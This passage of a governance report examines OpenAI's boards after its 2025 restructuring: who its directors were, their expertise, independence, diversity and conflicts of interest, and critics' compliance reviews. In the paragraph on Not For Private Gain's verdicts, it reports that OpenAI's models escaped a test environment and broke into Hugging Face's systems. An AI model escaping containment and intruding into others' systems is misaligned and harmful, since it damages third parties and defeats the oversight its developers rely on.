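Christiano's appointment met the two-director requirement as Delaware worded it. With him and Kolter, the Foundation had two directors who did not sit on the PBC's board, seven weeks before the deadline of 28 October 2026.

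California's wording leaves a small doubt about whether Christiano qualifies as the second director. It required "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the memorandum's abbreviation for the nonprofit), besides the SSC's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" meant in office when the parties signed in October 2025, Christiano would not qualify, and one of the existing directors would have had to leave the PBC's board. OpenAI once seemed to expect this, since its website said a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. But "current" can also mean in office at the deadline, which fits Delaware's version and the evident purpose of having a second director without duties to the PBC.

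OpenAI's critics have accepted the second reading. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the first year under the agreement, counted Christiano's appointment as meeting the requirement but called it the "bare minimum". Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards. Christiano did have the safety expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for in a new director.

### Not For Private Gain's assessment

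The campaign published its own review of OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, before Christiano's appointment. It gave these verdicts on the commitments that most affect the directors:

| Commitment | Verdict | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove PBC directors | Compliant | It still holds the Class N stock |
| The SSC can halt a release | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delays |
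| PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | Security incidents during the year |
| The PBC gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No known staff for overseeing the PBC, and no Foundation chief executive |
| Most PBC directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Directors' outside business interests |
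| Directors on both boards take annual training | Presumed compliant | No public information |
| A second Foundation-only director within a year | To be determined | Nobody appointed yet |

The verdict on the mission-only rule is based mostly on one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required".

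This is good evidence of poor safety decisions inside the PBC, but it does not show that any director put profit before the mission, or even knew about the problem in time. Not For Private Gain acknowledged that it did not know whether the SSC had played any part. OpenAI said afterwards that the SSC would oversee its investigation.

The complaint about staff has firmer support. The Foundation had hired people to make grants, but the campaign found no sign that anyone worked full time on supervising the PBC. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he indicated that it did not, called it a "grantmaking organization", and said it was the PBC that "ensures safety". The question was about research, which the Foundation had never promised to do itself, so his answer does not prove that he had forgotten its supervisory role. But he chaired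 both boards, and the 2025 terms give the Foundation's committee the final say on whether the PBC's models are safe to release.

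## Did the new directors have the right expertise, independence and range of backgrounds?

Complaints about the new board started within a week of the settlement. *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) reports the views of two corporate board advisers on Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Greg Lau of RSR Partners expected Taylor and Summers to bring "a sense of order" but wanted directors who understood AI and the debate over its direction. Patricia Lenkov of Agility Executive Search wanted legal and cybersecurity knowledge, more governance experience, and people from other parts of the world. She also thought three directors were too few to challenge one another.

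### What the directors had done before

OpenAI later appointed people from most of these fields. The table below compares the board on four dates. The classification is the author's own, based on the directors' published careers. Work at OpenAI counts towards research and safety but not the last two rows.

| Experience | Early November 2023 (6 directors) | March 2024 (7) | January 2025 (10) | December 2025 (8) |
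|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research: has worked as a machine learning researcher | 1: Sutskever | 0 | 1: Kolter | 1: Kolter |
| AI safety: has worked on safety research or policy | 2: Sutskever, Toner | 0 | 1: Kolter | 1: Kolter |
| Security: has run the defence of computer networks | 0 | 0 | 1: Nakasone | 1: Nakasone |
| Law: has practised as a lawyer | 0 | 1: Seligman | 2: Seligman, Ogunlesi | 2: Seligman, Ogunlesi |
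| Charity leadership: has headed a charity or nonprofit university | 0 | 3: Desmond-Hellmann, Simo, Summers | 3: Desmond-Hellmann, Simo, Summers | 1: Desmond-Hellmann |
| Large companies: has led one, or a main division of one | 0 | 4: Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo, Taylor | 5: the same four and Ogunlesi | 4: Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Ogunlesi, Taylor |

Some entries are debatable. McCauley advised an AI governance institute, so she would be in the safety row under a looser test. Seligman held leadership roles at two New York charities but, as far as is known, did not run either. D'Angelo would be in the last row if Quora counted as a large company.

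None of these changes would alter the general pattern. By January 2025 the board had the lawyers, security specialist and experienced managers that Lenkov had asked for, but less of what Lau wanted. It had no AI researcher or safety specialist from March to August 2024, and OpenAI broke up the superalignment team during that period. When OpenAI appointed Ogunlesi, it wrote of the board's "depth" in several fields including AI safety, but Kolter was the only director with expertise in AI safety.

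### Was one safety researcher enough?

A board like OpenAI's arguably needs governance experience more than technical knowledge. Directors choose the chief executive, question managers' reports and decide whom to believe. They do not test models, and they can hire specialists when they need them. The old board had two directors with safety backgrounds and still handled Sam Altman's dismissal badly, as Sutskever later conceded.

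OpenAI's staff made a harsher version of this argument in the letter they signed during the crisis, telling the directors "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" (quoted in Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). The signatories wanted two new lead independent directors and named Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd, neither of them an AI safety researcher. But the staff were trying to force the directors out, so their letter is better evidence of how badly relations had broken down than of what a director needs to know.

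A director who has governance experience but cannot judge a safety test has to trust someone who can. If that person is the manager who wants to release the model, the director provides little supervision. Kolter gave the board an alternative to trusting management, but no colleague could check his judgement. He could raise an alarm, but he had one of four votes on the Safety and Security Committee and would need to persuade people who could not easily assess his reasons.

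The restructuring widened this gap. Kolter has no vote on the PBC's board, so at the end of 2025 the company that builds the models had no voting director with a background in AI research or safety. Some of its directors did know software well. Taylor helped create Google Maps, and D'Angelo runs a technology company. Christiano's appointment in 2026 gave the Foundation a second safety specialist, but he too only observes the PBC's meetings.

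Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. OpenAI already has one, so the law would mainly stop later OpenAI directors from abolishing it. A committee also needs members who understand the subject, and OpenAI had barely met that need by the end of 2025.

### The objection to Nakasone

Nakasone's appointment drew the angriest reaction of any director's. Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about the National Security Agency's (NSA) surveillance in 2013, told people never to trust OpenAI or its products. He saw "only one reason" for putting a former NSA director on the board and called the appointment a betrayal of everyone's rights (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director*).

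The cryptographer Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University was also suspicious. TweakTown's *Edward Snowden warns public about OpenAI after it appointed an NSA director* quoted his prediction that mass surveillance would be the biggest application of AI. Critics could point to Nakasone's record. Tsai noted in *Former Head of NSA Joins OpenAI Board* that Nakasone wrote an article before leaving the agency supporting the renewal of Section 702, the law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Congress renewed it in April 2024, two months before he joined OpenAI's board.

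Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, took the opposite view. In Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024), he called Nakasone a "huge get" and said nobody in the security community was more respected. He mentioned Nakasone's expertise in cybersecurity, his knowledge of election security and his realism about China.

Snowden was wrong that there could be only one reason to appoint Nakasone. OpenAI had to protect its model weights and customers' data from attacks by capable governments, and few people knew more about such attacks than Nakasone. Snowden's post also offered no evidence that Nakasone would help his old agency get at users' conversations. But Warner's praise does not resolve the worry about privacy, because someone can be excellent at defending networks and also favour broad surveillance powers. OpenAI could have reduced the worry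 by stating what user data its directors may see and how it would handle a conflict between the government's interests and its users', but it did neither when it announced the appointment.

### Women, race and outlook

The interim board consisted of three white men. *Sam Altman is back at OpenAI. Where are the women?* (Adamczyk and Abrams, 2023) reports that observers contrasted this with OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity. The appointment of Summers did not help, because as president of Harvard he had suggested that innate differences between the sexes held women back in science and engineering. He later apologised.

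Two members of Congress, Emanuel Cleaver and Barbara Lee, wrote to Altman and the board in mid-December 2023 to ask that OpenAI "move expeditiously in diversifying its board" (quoted in Thorbecke, *OpenAI’s technology is upending our everyday lives*). They connected the industry's lack of diversity with discrimination by AI systems. According to The Hub, they also wrote that the choice of directors would show whether OpenAI was sincere about its diversity commitments.

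Taylor answered that he, Summers and D'Angelo "strongly believe diversity is essential". On 5 January 2024 he and Altman replied formally to the lawmakers, calling a diverse board a top priority and mentioning a search firm (Republic World, *OpenAI answers CBC concerns on lack of diversity in board*, 2024). Two months later OpenAI appointed three women to its board.

Women held two of six seats before Altman's dismissal, none of the three on the interim board, and three of seven in March 2024, their largest share. The next three directors were all men, so women held three of ten seats in January 2025. Simo's move into management and Summers's resignation left two women among eight directors at the end of 2025, a smaller share than on the board that dismissed Altman. After three more men joined in 2026, women held two of 11 seats.

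The board's racial makeup changed later, when Ogunlesi, who was born in Nigeria, became the first Black director since Hurd left in July 2023. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a former head of AI at the World Economic Forum, had told VentureBeat that she wanted directors from outside the United States who had not been educated there. Ogunlesi partly fit that description, since he took his first degree at Oxford.

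Critics wanted a more diverse board for two reasons. The first was fairness to the people AI affects. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, told Thorbecke that AI systems already help decide who gets a job, a mortgage or medical insurance, and that the people overseeing them should reflect the communities affected. The second was that a diverse board would help prevent biased products. This is harder to establish, because directors do not choose training data or check a model's answers. But they can ask managers whether anyone has done so, and directors who have experienced discrimination may be more likely to ask.

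Elon Musk rejected the criticism about diversity. He wrote that what mattered was having directors who "deeply understand AI and will stand up to Sam". Musk was not neutral about Altman, but he had identified a separate problem, since directors of different sexes and races can still think alike about how fast to build and sell AI.

The old board had been divided over how much to worry about AI's possible harms. IMD, the Swiss business school, observed after Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their seats that all three had been worried. Adamczyk and Abrams thought the reshuffle had replaced cautious directors with people who seemed keener to commercialise the technology. That description is too simple for D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat. It fits the later appointments somewhat better, since most of the new directors had held top positions in large organisations,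 but we can't predict from a successful career how a director will vote on a dangerous model.

Other suggestions would have changed the board more. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, proposed a working artist and wanted outsiders who were willing to upset people. Chavez, in *The People OpenAI Should Consider for Its New Board*, asked for a data ethicist, a philosopher of mind, a neuroscientist, a political strategist and a computer scientist with interdisciplinary expertise. By the end of 2025, Kolter was the director who most closely matched any of these suggestions. Buolamwini had warned that a seat is not enough without power to make decisions. The women on the board did fairly well by that measure. Seligman, for example, had sat on the safety committee since it began.

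### Who decides whether a director is independent?

The memorandum with the California Attorney General requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent. An independent director may not be an employee or manager and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The PBC's own board decides whether someone meets the second condition. Its decision affects who can sit on the PBC's committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, because only independent directors are eligible.

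OpenAI had previously used a narrower idea of independence. According to a summary of the OpenAI Files reposted on chachara.club, it treated directors as independent if they held no OpenAI equity, and so overlooked their investments in companies that gained from its partnerships. The Files, published in June 2025, are a collection of criticisms compiled by two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project. Nolan (2025) noted in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the material had already appeared in the press. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment.

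Three directors had outside interests that raise obvious questions:

- Taylor is chief executive of Sierra, which he co-founded and launched in February 2024 with $110 million from investors. It builds customer service chatbots for businesses and buys models from OpenAI and others.
- D'Angelo runs Quora and its chat service Poe, the conflict that Loeber had pointed out in 2023.
- Ogunlesi holds senior posts at Global Infrastructure Partners and BlackRock. Infrastructure investors stand to profit when AI companies spend heavily on data centres and power.

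Taylor defended his position in *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself* (Robison, 2024), saying that his job at OpenAI was governance, not daily operations, and that Sierra was a customer and did not compete directly. He said he would withdraw from decisions "whenever there is a potential for overlap". Recusing himself would work for a contract between the two companies, but less well for decisions about the price of OpenAI's models or its plans to sell chatbots to businesses, which affect Sierra but are too central for a chair to avoid. Reid Hoffman left the board in 2023 over comparable interests, so Taylor was applying a looser standard to himself than Hoffman had.

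D'Angelo and Ogunlesi do not appear to have made a similar promise in public. D'Angelo's case is delicate because he sits on the safety committee, which can delay models that Poe might sell or have to compete with. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that the committee needed more independence, and that he hoped for a body with no incentive to pursue profits.

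Obsolete argued that all three men plausibly fail California's test, along with Altman, who fails it automatically as an employee. If so, only four of the PBC's eight directors were independent on the day of the restructuring, one short of a majority, and only three of seven were after Summers resigned. The PBC board itself counted seven of eight and then six of seven, so whether OpenAI was keeping its commitment depends almost entirely on who applies the definition.

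Boards normally judge their own members' independence. Stock exchanges allow this but set fixed limits on matters such as payments between a company and a director's own firm. California's memorandum has no such limits, so a stock market listing could bring a stricter test than the one the attorney general obtained.

The rules for when directors must withdraw from decisions are also hard to assess. OpenAI did not publish the wording of its stronger conflict-of-interest policy when it announced the policy in March 2024. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan were still asking about OpenAI's protections against conflicts of interest, according to The Verge (2024). California's memorandum calls for "robust" policies without specifying when a director must stand aside. The OpenAI Files objected that nobody had announced a recusal from the decision to restructure. That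 decision affected the value of OpenAI's business and could therefore affect its suppliers and customers.

None of this shows that a director voted to benefit his own company. People who know the AI business well usually have money or a job in it, and a board without any such people would understand less of what managers told it. That is a reason to publish the recusal rules rather than leave recusal to the directors' discretion.

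### From supervising Altman to working for him

Simo's case shows another weakness in the definition. OpenAI counted her as independent before she took a senior job under Altman. A director who hopes for such a job has a reason to please the chief executive, but colleagues cannot know that the director's independence is in doubt while that hope stays private.

Nothing suggests that Simo went easy on Altman to get the job. Her experience suited it, and her time on the board had taught her how OpenAI worked. It is not publicly known when the two began discussing the position, or whether she then withdrew from decisions about his pay or about the restructuring, which the board was pursuing while she was a member. Benson Varghese, a lawyer quoted by Nonprofit Quarterly, warned that when a nonprofit's board overlaps too much with the business's leadership, "it becomes hard to tell whose interests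 are being served". The memorandum does not require a waiting period between leaving the board and joining management. Such a period would reduce the temptation for directors to go easy on a chief executive in the hope of a job, but OpenAI would sometimes lose a good candidate.

### The exchange in The Economist

Former and current directors argued about these questions in public only once. On 26 May 2024 The Economist published an article in which Toner and McCauley stood by Altman's dismissal. According to The Decoder, they accused him of working against the board's oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying". They thought his return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff were bad signs. Business Insider reported that they concluded AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves.

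Taylor and Summers replied four days later. They cited the WilmerHale review's finding that concerns about the pace of development had not caused Altman's dismissal. They wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that they agreed AI needed effective regulation. They also pointed to the new safety committee, and Business Insider quoted them as saying the board was taking "commensurate steps" on safety and security.

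Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, doubted that the reply was in good faith. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he argued that the old directors had shown their own good faith by giving up their seats when the company might otherwise have collapsed.

Later sworn testimony favours Toner and McCauley's account of Altman's honesty, though not decisively, because Sutskever had not checked some of his allegations. Warren and Trahan's letter also cited a 2022 case when testers in India used an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Taylor and Summers were describing a later period, so their account could also be true, but it is weak evidence because directors may not notice when a chief executive withholds information.

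Their claim about safety is better supported now than when they made it. The committee they cited was then two days old and could only give advice. It later gained the power to halt releases and, according to Kolter, used it.

The restructuring is the most direct evidence on whether OpenAI could govern itself. While Taylor and Summers were both on the board, OpenAI initially proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, and the main safeguards in the final version resulted from its talks with the attorneys general. Toner and McCauley had argued that government would have to provide this kind of protection.
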